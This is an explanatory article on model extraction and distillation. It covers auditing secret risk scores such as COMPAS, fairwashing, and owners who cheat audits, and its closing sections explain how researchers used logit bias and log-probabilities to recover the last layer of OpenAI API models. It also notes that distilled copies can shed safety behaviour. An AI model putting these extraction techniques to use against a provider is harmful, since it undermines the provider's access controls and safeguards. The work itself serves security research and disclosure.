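# Model extraction and distillation: a way for outsiders to study AI models and a way to copy them

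## How a model can be studied or copied through its answers

Model extraction means recovering a machine-learning model's parameters, design details or behaviour from its answers to queries. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Anyone who can send a model questions and keep the replies can attempt both without access to the computer that holds the model. This includes every paying customer of the large AI companies.

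Auditors and academics query models to find out how they behave. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, gave the example of Google's fast, low-cost Gemini Flash series in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Other people distil models against the owner's wishes, and in 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported campaigns to train rival models on their systems' answers. Distillation that the teacher model's owner has forbidden is called unauthorised distillation. Companies also call it "illicit distillation" or a "distillation attack", and the US government calls it "adversarial distillation".

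### What an API returns and what it withholds

A company that sells a model usually keeps it on its own servers and lets customers' programs reach it through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns mainly text. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token according to those probabilities. Some APIs also return some of these intermediate values. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page describes an option to receive log-probabilities (the logarithms of those probabilities) for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, on models that support it.

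GPT-6 Astra does not return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the request for them whenever the model reasons before answering, and Astra's reasoning cannot be switched off, unlike that of cheaper models such as GPT-6 Luna.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. Customers used to see more of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, returned its full trace, but the Claude 4 models that followed return a summary, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, part of Amazon's AWS cloud documentation. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, says that no setting returns the raw trace, that a separate model writes the summary, and that many models return no summary unless the developer asks for one. Anthropic still sends the full trace in encrypted form,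 so that the customer's program can hand it back on the next turn, and charges for every token of it. OpenAI also offers only a summary. It removes earlier reasoning from a conversation when the customer moves to a less capable model or another organisation, and lists this among its "safeguards against distillation".

The API does not give users access to the full trace, the training data or the weights. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine the model's behaviour.

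Suppose a researcher sends a lender's model 10,000 invented loan applications, in pairs that differ only in the applicant's postcode. The researcher can then compare the approval rates within pairs to measure the model's behaviour, solve for the weights that would produce exactly those answers to recover its parameters, or train a new model, called a student, on the applications and answers. The lender sees only the queries, which could be identical in all three cases, though their volume and pattern may hint at the researcher's purpose.

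### Three unknowns, three queries

How much the answers give away depends heavily on the model, and the extreme case is an old one. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied the prediction services that Amazon, Google, BigML and others then sold. These returned a precise confidence score with each answer. Take a logistic regression with two features, which estimates the probability p of, say, a loan default from two numbers x₁ and x₂:

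p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

It has three unknowns: the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b. Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

so each confidence score supplies one linear equation, and three suitable inputs are enough. With some invented scores the working looks like this:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Confidence p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1.0 | b = −1 |
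| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1.0 | w₁ + b = 1, so w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5, so w₂ = 0.5 |

The copy now agrees with the original everywhere. For the input (1, 1), which nobody has sent, both give 0.818.

With d features, the attacker needs d + 1 queries, however many records the owner used for training. The two-class datasets that Tramèr and colleagues tried required 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service. Leaving out the confidence scores makes extraction harder but doesn't prevent it. A label alone (default or no default) reveals only which side of a boundary the input falls on, so the attacker has to search for the boundary. For some types of model, this took up to 100 times more queries.

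Neural networks also take more work, because the equations are no longer linear and the attacker must search for weights that fit. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, Tramèr and colleagues used 4,450 queries to build a copy that matched the original on about 99.8% of inputs. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of the field, estimates that this kind of equation-solving takes one to four queries per parameter, provided the attacker already knows the architecture.

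The effort required grows with the number of parameters, so this approach is hard to apply to a model with billions of them. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) proved that extracting some networks only two layers deep takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with their width. The paper also showed that answers alone cannot determine the weights of a common type of network, because doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. An outsider can at most recover a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same output for every input.

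### Training a student

Distillation copies a model's behaviour rather than its weights. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to transfer what a large model (the teacher) had learned to a model small enough to deploy (the student). They built on the observation that the teacher's probabilities for wrong answers carry information. An image classifier shown a picture of a BMW may give a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and a student can learn from the ratio between them which things resemble each other.

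Numbers that small barely affect training as they stand. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every logit z by a temperature T before converting to probabilities:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the teacher's logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 5 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. At T = 5 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the student can learn from all three. It does so by minimising

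L = α · T² · H(p(T), q(T)) + (1 − α) · H(y, q(1))

Here q is the student's probabilities and y is the correct label. The cross-entropy H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ is smallest, for a given p, when q equals p. The weight α balances imitating the teacher against predicting the correct label, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with most of the weight on imitating the teacher. The factor T² compensates for gradients that shrink as the temperature T rises.

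Training on the teacher's probabilities instead of ordinary labels greatly improved a speech recogniser that had only 3% of the data. The share of test frames it classified correctly rose from 44.5% to 57.0%, close to the 58.9% reached by a model trained on all the data. In another experiment, the student's training data contained no handwritten 3s, but after one adjustment to its bias it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

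A customer of a commercial language model cannot compute that loss, because the API does not return the full list of probabilities. It returns text, which amounts to one token drawn from the list at each position. The student then minimises

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's reply. If the teacher samples at temperature 1, the average of this loss over many replies equals the cross-entropy with its full probabilities, so in the long run the student is aiming at the same target. Each single reply is a noisy stand-in for it, though. A token with probability 0.007 turns up about once in 150 draws, and one with probability 0.00005 about once in 20,000, whereas a full list reports both at once. Long texts also hardly ever repeat the same context, so the student has to average over a great many related ones. That is why training on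 text alone needs more data.

It is hard to say in general how much more a student learns from a teacher's probabilities than from its sampled answers. The speech experiment is only suggestive, because it compared the teacher's probabilities with correct labels, not with samples from the teacher. The gap also narrows when the teacher is nearly certain of everything, because its probabilities then look much like plain labels, as *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out. A long answer, unlike a classifier's output, can also show the method behind a solution. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives this as the reason many US developers hide reasoning traces. It adds that a developer can also use a stronger model's answers as new training examples,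 to clean existing data, and to grade a student's own attempts.

These methods do not give outsiders the original model itself. Toner told the senators that distillation can only be one part of a larger training process and cannot "steal" a model wholesale.

### Fidelity and accuracy

A copy can be judged by its fidelity or its task accuracy, depending on who wants it. Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity as how often the copy gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong, over a chosen range of inputs. Task accuracy is how often the copy is right. If a model errs on 10 out of 100 yes-or-no cases, a copy that gives all the same answers has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, while a copy that differs only by correcting those 10 errors has 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy.

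An auditor wants the copy with the mistakes in it. Auditors who cannot open a model sometimes train a surrogate, a copy that behaves like the original and that they can examine instead, and look in it for, say, a penalty on applicants from one district. If the surrogate has corrected the original's errors along the way, the very thing they were looking for may have gone. A competitor has no use for the errors and would be glad to beat the original. (Auditors are not alone in caring about fidelity. Someone who hopes to slip spam past a filter also needs a faithful copy to practise on.)

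A copy's accuracy and its agreement with the original rise together over most of the range. Jagielski and colleagues sent 250 queries to a classifier of house-number images, added unlabelled images, and trained a copy that was 95.8% accurate. The original, trained on about 73,000 labelled images, was 97.4% accurate. The copy agreed with the original 96.4% of the time, which would be good enough for a competitor.

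Even a copy trained on the same data and by the same method as the original can give different answers, because the starting weights and the order of the data vary by chance. When Jagielski and colleagues tested such copies on pictures of clothing, they matched the original on only about 93.4% of ordinary test images and about 60% of random inputs. They matched most easily on the most typical images. Earlier work reviewed in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) found that knowing the original's architecture raises fidelity, but outsiders often do not know it. An auditor therefore has to show that a surrogate matches the original for the people or cases in dispute, since high average agreement does not establish this.

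### Structured access

These techniques bear on one of the main safety arguments for offering models through APIs. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane notes that a file of weights is both information people can copy and a tool they can use. Publishing the file gives people both, while structured access gives them only the tool, through an interface the developer controls. The developer can then decide who uses the model and for what, watch for abuse, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Those controls work only if users cannot alter the model or build their own version that lacks the controls, so structured access has to prevent reproduction as well as misuse.

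Shevlane meant the scheme to leave room for outside scrutiny. Outside researchers might, for example, send the developer a tool for analysing the model's inner workings, and the developer would run it and return the results. Shevlane answered the objection that the scheme concentrates power in developers' hands by saying that governments could set the terms of access and require a minimum level of access for independent researchers.

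The scheme depends on letting people use a model without giving them the knowledge needed to rebuild it. Extraction puts that separation in doubt, because every answer reveals something about the model. Shevlane recognised the threat and suggested query quotas as one check. A quota is almost useless for a simple logistic model, which a customer can copy completely with a few dozen queries. It should work better for a large language model, because training a student model on its answers takes a great many of them, but a thorough audit may need a great many too. The other obvious remedy is to return less with each answer, but this takes log-probabilities and reasoning traces away from auditors as well as copyists. Once somebody has trained a student, the original developer's safeguards (the training, filters and account checks meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm) no longer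 govern how the student is used.

People who have read the same company reports disagree about how much damage bulk copying does. CNAS treats it as a way around companies' defences for their weights, and argues that policymakers have enough evidence to act without waiting for exact measurements. Toner accepts that distillation gives Chinese developers a boost but doubts that it is the main reason they keep pace, and says the public evidence is unclear on how much it contributes. She also warns in her testimony that companies must not use worries about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold what governments and the public need to know about the risks.

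## Auditing secret risk scores by training a readable copy

COMPAS is a commercial score, from 1 to 10, that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its formula is secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of several thousand defendants from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, and reported that the scores were biased against Black people. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) used the same records, rather than queries to COMPAS, to train a surrogate, a copy simple enough for a person to read.

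### Training two models and subtracting

The method needs a table with one row per person. Each row holds facts about the person (such as age and number of prior offences), the secret model's score, and what happened later, such as a new arrest or a default on a loan. Tan and colleagues train two models on this table. The mimic model, a student in the sense of the last section, learns to predict the score by minimising the average squared difference between its predictions and the real scores. The outcome model learns to predict what happened later and is not given the scores.

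Both models have the same additive form:

g(y) = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the prediction, g puts it on a convenient scale, and each hᵢ is a curve showing how much one feature adds to or subtracts from the risk. The hᵢⱼ terms do the same for pairs of features. An auditor can plot the curve for age and read off how much being 19 raises or lowers the predicted risk. Because the contributions add up, the auditor can also subtract one model's curve from the other's, which nobody knows how to do sensibly with two neural networks. If the mimic model adds 0.4 for some feature and the outcome model adds 0.1 (invented figures), the secret score seems to add 0.3 more for that feature than the records justify.

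The subtraction only makes sense if both models use the same scale. COMPAS scores already rose in a straight line with the log-odds of reoffending, ln(p / (1 − p)). Two of the other scores in the study did not, so Tan and colleagues first transformed them so that they did. They also trained both models many times on different parts of the data to get a confidence interval for each difference.

They checked the method on two scores whose workings they partly knew. One was a rule that other researchers had proposed for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon: three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. Trained on 126,457 stops and 40 features, the copy recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The other was a Chicago Police score for the risk of being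 involved in a shooting. The department had published 16 facts about each person and said that the score used only eight. The copy was trained on all 16 and put no weight on the eight that the department said it didn't use, which included race and sex.

### What the comparison found

The COMPAS copy and the outcome model treated prior offences similarly, but the copy rated African Americans as riskier, and white people as less risky, than the outcomes warranted. It also rated women's risk too high and men's too low. It predicted low risk for defendants aged 18 and 19, the ages at which the outcome model predicted the highest risk.

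Tan and colleagues warn that historical discrimination may have biased the outcomes too. The records show arrests, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the outcome model overestimates their risk. In that case, the comparison makes COMPAS's own overestimate look smaller than it is.

Lending Club, an online lender, publishes its ratings and the outcome of each loan. In the loans from 2007 to 2011, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime crisis, than it did later. The copy of the company's score showed the same interaction but much more weakly, perhaps because Lending Club updated its model cautiously and with a lag. Few auditors would have looked for this result, and an audit that picks one or two protected features in advance would have missed it.

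### When the copy's explanation holds for the original

The COMPAS copy was inaccurate, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 2 points on the 10-point scale. A random forest, which is more flexible but harder to read, did no better. Adding 3,000 more people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on just 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. So the main problem doesn't seem to have been the copy's simplicity or too few people in the training data. Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS used facts about defendants that ProPublica's table lacked.

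They devised a test for whether the secret model uses facts that the auditors do not have. If it uses such a fact, and the fact predicts the outcome, then the mimic model and the outcome model should both make errors on the same people. For COMPAS, the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13, which is small but clearly above zero. For the other three scores, the correlation was zero or close to it. The test would miss a hidden input that affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome, and an auditor would badly want to find that kind of input.

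A missing input also changes what the copy's explanation means. Suppose that a secret score adds one point for each missed court date, that the auditors have no record of missed dates, and that one racial group has missed half a date more on average. The copy will add half a point for belonging to that group. This correctly reflects that its members get higher scores than people who otherwise look the same in the records, but the secret formula itself counts missed dates, not race. Tan and colleagues included race in the copy on purpose, whether or not the original used it, because a model can absorb racial bias through correlated facts such as income or education. The race curve in the COMPAS copy is therefore decent evidence about who gets high scores, but it only weakly supports conclusions about why they get them.

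The copy is also unreliable where there is little data. Only 3% of the people in the COMPAS records were between 18 and 20, and 0.5% were over 70, which may partly explain the odd results for the youngest and oldest defendants.

An auditor who can query the model can fill such gaps with invented cases. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, gave this job to GPT-6 Astra. They trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke, planted a flaw in each of 24 copies, mixed in 8 clean models, and let Astra do nothing but run code that queried them. On average its surrogates accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, missing only the smallest of the reversed risk factors. (A script written by people who knew which three kinds of flaw to look for found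 all 24.)

This fidelity made the surrogates harder to read, since the typical one had 128 terms. Astra also reported far too many problems. Of the 1,089 that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test fixed in advance, mostly because the effect was present in the model but small.

Even a very faithful copy can mislead about the world. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found surrogates that closely matched a neural network but, in several cases, predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. These surrogates had copied most of the network's behaviour but missed the part that made it better than simpler models.

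### Fairwashing

So far the auditor has chosen the copy, but if the owner supplies it, the owner can pick a flattering one. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) gave this practice its name and defined it as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. The paper measured unfairness by the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable decision.

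Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

(1 − β) · error + β · unfairness + λK

where the error is the share of cases in which the list disagrees with the secret model, K is the number of rules, and λ penalises long lists. Raising β makes the search care more about looking fair. On US census data, the secret model had a gap of 0.13 between men and women in predicting high incomes. LaundryML found a rule list that agreed with it 90.8% of the time and had a gap of only 0.058. On the ProPublica data the gap fell from 0.17 to 0.08, but the list agreed with the original on only 74.8% of cases, so an auditor who checked it against real decisions would have good reason to object.

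Explaining away a single decision is easier because the explanation only has to match the original model on that one case. For each of 2,634 women the income model had rejected, the program could find rules that gave the same answer and showed no gap among similar people.

Fidelity to past decisions doesn't rule out fairwashing either. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) showed that fairwashed explanations also hold up for people outside the group they were built for, and can transfer to other models. They suggest measuring the risk by computing the range of unfairness among high-fidelity copies. It would be good for honest auditors to do this too. An auditor who trains the copy takes the choice of copy away from the model's owner, but still ends up with one of many that fit about equally well.

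### Owners who change the model or its answers

COMPAS had produced the Broward County scores for use on real defendants, and the county handed them over, so the owner had no chance to prepare for the audit. An auditor who queries a live system loses this advantage. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool for advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches itself, and deleted what came up.

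An owner might also answer the audit honestly and change the model afterwards. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) assume that the new model must give the same answers as the old one to every audited query, since the auditor could ask again. They prove that if the owner's type of model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no strategy for choosing queries beats picking them at random, because the answer about one applicant carries no information about any other. The parity gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2, and after an auditor has queried a tenth of each group, the owner can still move it within a range of 1.8. In experiments on census data, an owner using flexible tree-based models could still move the gap across almost the whole range, while one using linear models could move it very little.

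Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, worked out how much unfairness an owner can always add after an audit of a given size. The increase in the gap is at least

(N − B) / s

where B is the number of audited people, s is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of people whose decisions the owner could flip to widen the gap. Take two groups of 1,000, with half of each approved. The owner could approve the 500 rejected people in one group and reject the 500 approved people in the other, so N is 1,000. An audit of 200 people blocks at most 200 of these changes, and the gap can still go from 0 to 0.8.

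These are worst cases. The theorems show that passing a small audit guarantees little, but they aren't evidence that owners cheat on this scale. A lender that flipped 800 decisions to harm one group would lose a lot of money. When Verma and colleagues restricted the owner to ordinary logistic regressions and neural networks, the added gap stayed below the bound.

Cheating during the audit takes less effort. Godinot and colleagues calculate that with 400 queries split evenly between two groups, an owner can hide an excess gap of 0.01 by altering two answers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues asked whether an auditor who knows roughly what the answers should be could catch this cheating. They count *Distill-and-Compare* as an early example of this approach, because its outcome model gives the auditor an independent benchmark. But their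 first result is that an owner who knows the benchmark can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. The auditor therefore can't rely on public data, which now includes ProPublica's.

Private labelled data help, because an owner who alters too many answers will get suspiciously many wrong. Even so, in experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, an owner could typically hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the audit to 5,000 queries reduced the gap an owner could hide to zero in only one of the four combinations of task and model they plotted, which involved the easy task of telling whether a person in a photo is smiling.

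The 2026 protocol from Godinot and colleagues instead hides from the owner which answers the auditor reads. The owner must first commit to answers for a large pool of cases, and the auditor then reads some of them using a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval. To be reasonably sure of passing, a dishonest owner has to falsify answers across the whole pool. The auditor also knows the true answers to a few cases and checks whether the owner has changed any of them. The chance of catching the owner often roughly doubled, though it stayed very low when one group was small. The method needs a regulator who can compel the owner to take part.

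Some owners would not need to lie, because many models are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, and an owner can choose among them. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained models on four public datasets, including the COMPAS records, and then edited their parameters. They could reverse the decision for all but one of the people they tested, while barely changing the model's accuracy or its other predictions. An auditor cannot detect such an edit through queries, but can with the training data and code. It is harder to catch an owner who trains many plausible models and keeps the most convenient one, because the disclosed code and data do produce that model. Chou and colleagues conclude that an auditor would also need a plan for the model search, registered before the search began.

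### Surrogates for large language models

A risk score is one number computed from a few dozen facts, but a language model takes in free text and usually returns free text. Most attempts to explain a language model through a surrogate therefore restrict the model to choosing among a few labels. *Learning to Explain* (2025) trains a readable student on a language model's classifications and explains each classification with typical example sentences. To keep the student close to the original model, it also uses scores for how much each word influenced that model's decision, but an API does not normally supply these scores.

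A copy may also resemble the original only in some respects. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), copies of a medical model kept much of its knowledge but not its safety behaviour, so they would be a poor guide to its safeguards.

Researchers often skip the training and study an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and inspect) in the hope that the findings carry over to closed ones. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a paper from Meta, tested this on eleven models, including GPT-4o and a Gemini model. They gave each model passages with yes-or-no questions and recorded

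ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

which an auditor can compute from the log-probabilities that some APIs return. Then they deleted one sentence at a time and measured how far ℓ moved. Two models agree on the answers if their values of ℓ rise and fall together, and agree on the reasons if the same deletions move both.

For the median pair, one model's ℓ accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of deleting sentences on one model accounted for only 45% of the variation in the effects on the other. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead, the second figure fell to 17%. Much of the agreement on answers arose because both models tended to answer correctly. Among questions with the same correct answer, agreement on answers was about as low as agreement on reasons. The open models' attention patterns, which show which words a model draws on as it processes a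 text, were very similar to one another but were almost no help in predicting which sentences affected another model.

For some questions, though, a stand-in was useful. When one sentence strongly supported the answer of Qwen 2.5-14B, an open-weight Chinese model, Qwen correctly identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o's answer 82% of the time. Choosing the sentence by word overlap was right 63% of the time, and choosing at random 29%. On the remaining two-thirds of questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time. That may be good enough to suggest where an auditor should look, but it is too unreliable to explain a particular decision to the person affected.

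Nobody can run the same test on the newest models. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 because those models don't return log-probabilities, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't either. An auditor could ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, but a hundred repetitions would give a probability near one half only to within about ten percentage points. If the model answers yes 99% of the time, the auditor would need thousands of repetitions to measure how deleting a single word changes that figure.

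## Recovering the last layer of OpenAI's production models

In March 2024 OpenAI changed how its API reports log-probabilities, because researchers had shown that customers could use them to recover some of a model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two commercial OpenAI models for under $20 and measured the width of three more. Google's PaLM-2 had the same weakness, and Google changed its API too.

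The companies had chosen not to publish these facts. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, architecture and training method out of its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety.

Carlini and colleagues started from the output layer, whereas earlier methods for exact extraction mostly worked from the input layer upwards. Those methods required changing an input by tiny amounts and measuring how the output changed, which is impossible with a language model because it accepts only whole tokens.

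### The rank argument

A language model passes a prompt through many layers and ends up with a list of h numbers, the hidden state. The number h is the model's width, or hidden dimension. One last matrix, W, turns the hidden state into a logit for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the hidden state and z is the list of logits. W has one row per token and h columns. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width h. Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so W turns a hidden state of only 4,096 numbers into 32,000 logits.

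A model with a vocabulary of five and a width of two shows why this matters. The numbers are invented:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, hidden state (1, 2) | Prompt 2, hidden state (3, 1) | Prompt 3, hidden state (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | 0 |

An outsider sees only the logits, but can notice that the third answer is twice the first plus the second. Every later answer will also be a mixture of the first two, because any pair of numbers is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). In linear algebra terms, the table of answers has rank two, however many prompts the outsider adds. Carlini and colleagues prove that, in general, the rank never exceeds h, and that it equals h once the outsider has enough answers, provided that the hidden states and the columns of W use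 all h dimensions.

Real answers contain rounding errors, so no answer is an exact mixture of the others. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, which splits the table into independent patterns and gives the size of each, called its singular value. For the three answers above, the singular values are 15.1, 4.0 and 0. Rounding would turn the zero into a very small number. The width is the number of values before the sharpest drop.

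On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, the number of sizeable singular values grew with every query up to 2,048 and then stopped. The method estimated the width to within one for five of six open-weight models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 although the width is 768, because the model's hidden states vary in only 757 directions at the precision at which it normally runs.

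The answers also reveal W, up to a point. In the example, the first two answers side by side already form a matrix with five rows and two columns. It equals W · G, where the columns of G are the two hidden states:

G = [ 1 3 ; 2 1 ]

The outsider doesn't know G, and more queries won't help. A different model could have W · G as its last matrix and G⁻¹ · g(p) as its hidden states, and it would give the same answers:

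(W · G) · (G⁻¹ · g(p)) = W · g(p)

This is a larger version of the ambiguity that Jagielski and colleagues found, in which doubling some weights and halving others changes nothing.

Later work narrowed what remains unknown about the last layer's matrix. Most models scale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, so the hidden states lie on a sphere and the logits on a stretched sphere, an ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid leaves only a rotation unknown, which roughly halves the number of unknown values. The model's answers can't reveal the rotation because it doesn't affect them. Carlini and colleagues had described this idea without an efficient way to carry it out. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives a procedure, and Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, used the same idea to recover the matrix of a toy model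 almost perfectly, apart from the rotation.

### Getting the logits out of the API

No company returned the full list of logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also had an option called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens by up to 100. Developers used it to ban words or keep answers within a fixed format.

Carlini and colleagues used it to bring hidden logits into view. They added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed those four into the top five alongside R, the token that the model would otherwise have preferred. If y is a reported log-probability, then for each of the four tokens

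zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

If B = 100 and the reported values are −2 for the token and −95 for R, then the token's logit is 7 below R's. Such differences are enough, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

At four tokens per query, a full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries, and the outsider needs more than h such lists to recover the matrix. Finding the width alone takes far fewer queries because the outsider only needs the logits of slightly more than h tokens for each prompt.

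### What they recovered from five OpenAI models

OpenAI gave permission in advance for tests on five models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

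OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5, which was still in use, and they agreed. To protect the weights, they recovered the matrices only for ada and babbage, and not for the other three models. With the best possible choice of G, the typical error in a recovered weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. For comparison, a matrix of random starting weights was off by about 0.02 on the open-weight models.

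The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or 131 million, which is about 2% of the total. It also can't be used on its own to answer a new prompt, because it only turns hidden states into logits, and all the other layers compute the hidden states.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to lower layers. The rank argument only works for a plain matrix multiplication, and the lower layers contain nonlinear steps. Khilar argues that the obstacle is more fundamental than the lack of a known method, because very different lower layers can produce identical answers. In one toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a lower matrix could change without affecting any output, because no input ever used them. The toy model's inputs varied in only eight dimensions, so we can infer little about real models from that proportion. Khilar leaves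 a proof for realistic architectures as an open question.

### The width of gpt-3.5-turbo

In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate of the number that OpenAI wanted to keep private, though for another version of gpt-3.5-turbo, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They had found the same weakness independently and put the cost of using it at under $1,000.

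Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 full answers in February 2024. This was difficult because the API gave varying results for the same query, as though it were switching between several slightly different copies of the model. The researchers told the copies apart by the gap between the log-probabilities of the top two tokens, which a bias on other tokens does not alter.

The singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted answers can only increase the measured width. About 500 corrupted answers would explain the difference. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token. Its total could be much higher if it was a mixture-of-experts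 model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time.

The guess is reasonable but not very secure, because not every OpenAI model has a width that is a power of two. Carlini and colleagues found that babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which is three times 512. A width of 4,608, which is nine times 512, would fall inside the range that Finlayson and colleagues measured. Carlini and colleagues had the right figure for the versions they tested but could not publish it, and nobody has confirmed the figure that Finlayson and colleagues published.

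The two teams also disagreed about what they had found. Carlini and colleagues treated it as a vulnerability, though they saw no immediate practical consequences. They left open whether such attacks threaten developers any more than distillation already does. Finlayson and colleagues preferred to call it a feature. They argued that knowing the width doesn't help a competitor improve a model, and that the set of answers a model can give works as a signature customers can use to check which model they are getting and whether it has changed.

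They did concede that an outsider who has already collected h independent answers can work out any further full list of probabilities from only h of its entries. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this cuts the queries per list from 20,000 or more to about 800. Hinton and colleagues trained their student models on full lists, so this could help someone distil the model. But a copyist could use the same 800 queries to get 800 ordinary written answers, each hundreds of tokens long, and would probably learn more from those. Neither paper gives any sign that a rival gained capability this way.

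### Disclosure and the fix

Security researchers who find a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the company privately, giving it a fixed time to make repairs, and then publishing. According to the team's blog post, which has the same title as the paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they thought of the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on the APIs of commercial language models. They had a working version in November and notified companies in December, including some that were not vulnerable, in case a variant of the attack would work on them. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out shortly afterwards.

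The researchers deleted all the data from the attack, which slightly limited what they could learn. They later worked out how to tell, from the same answers, which of two common methods a model uses to normalise its hidden states. They could apply the test to ada and babbage, but not to GPT-3.5, because they had already deleted its data.

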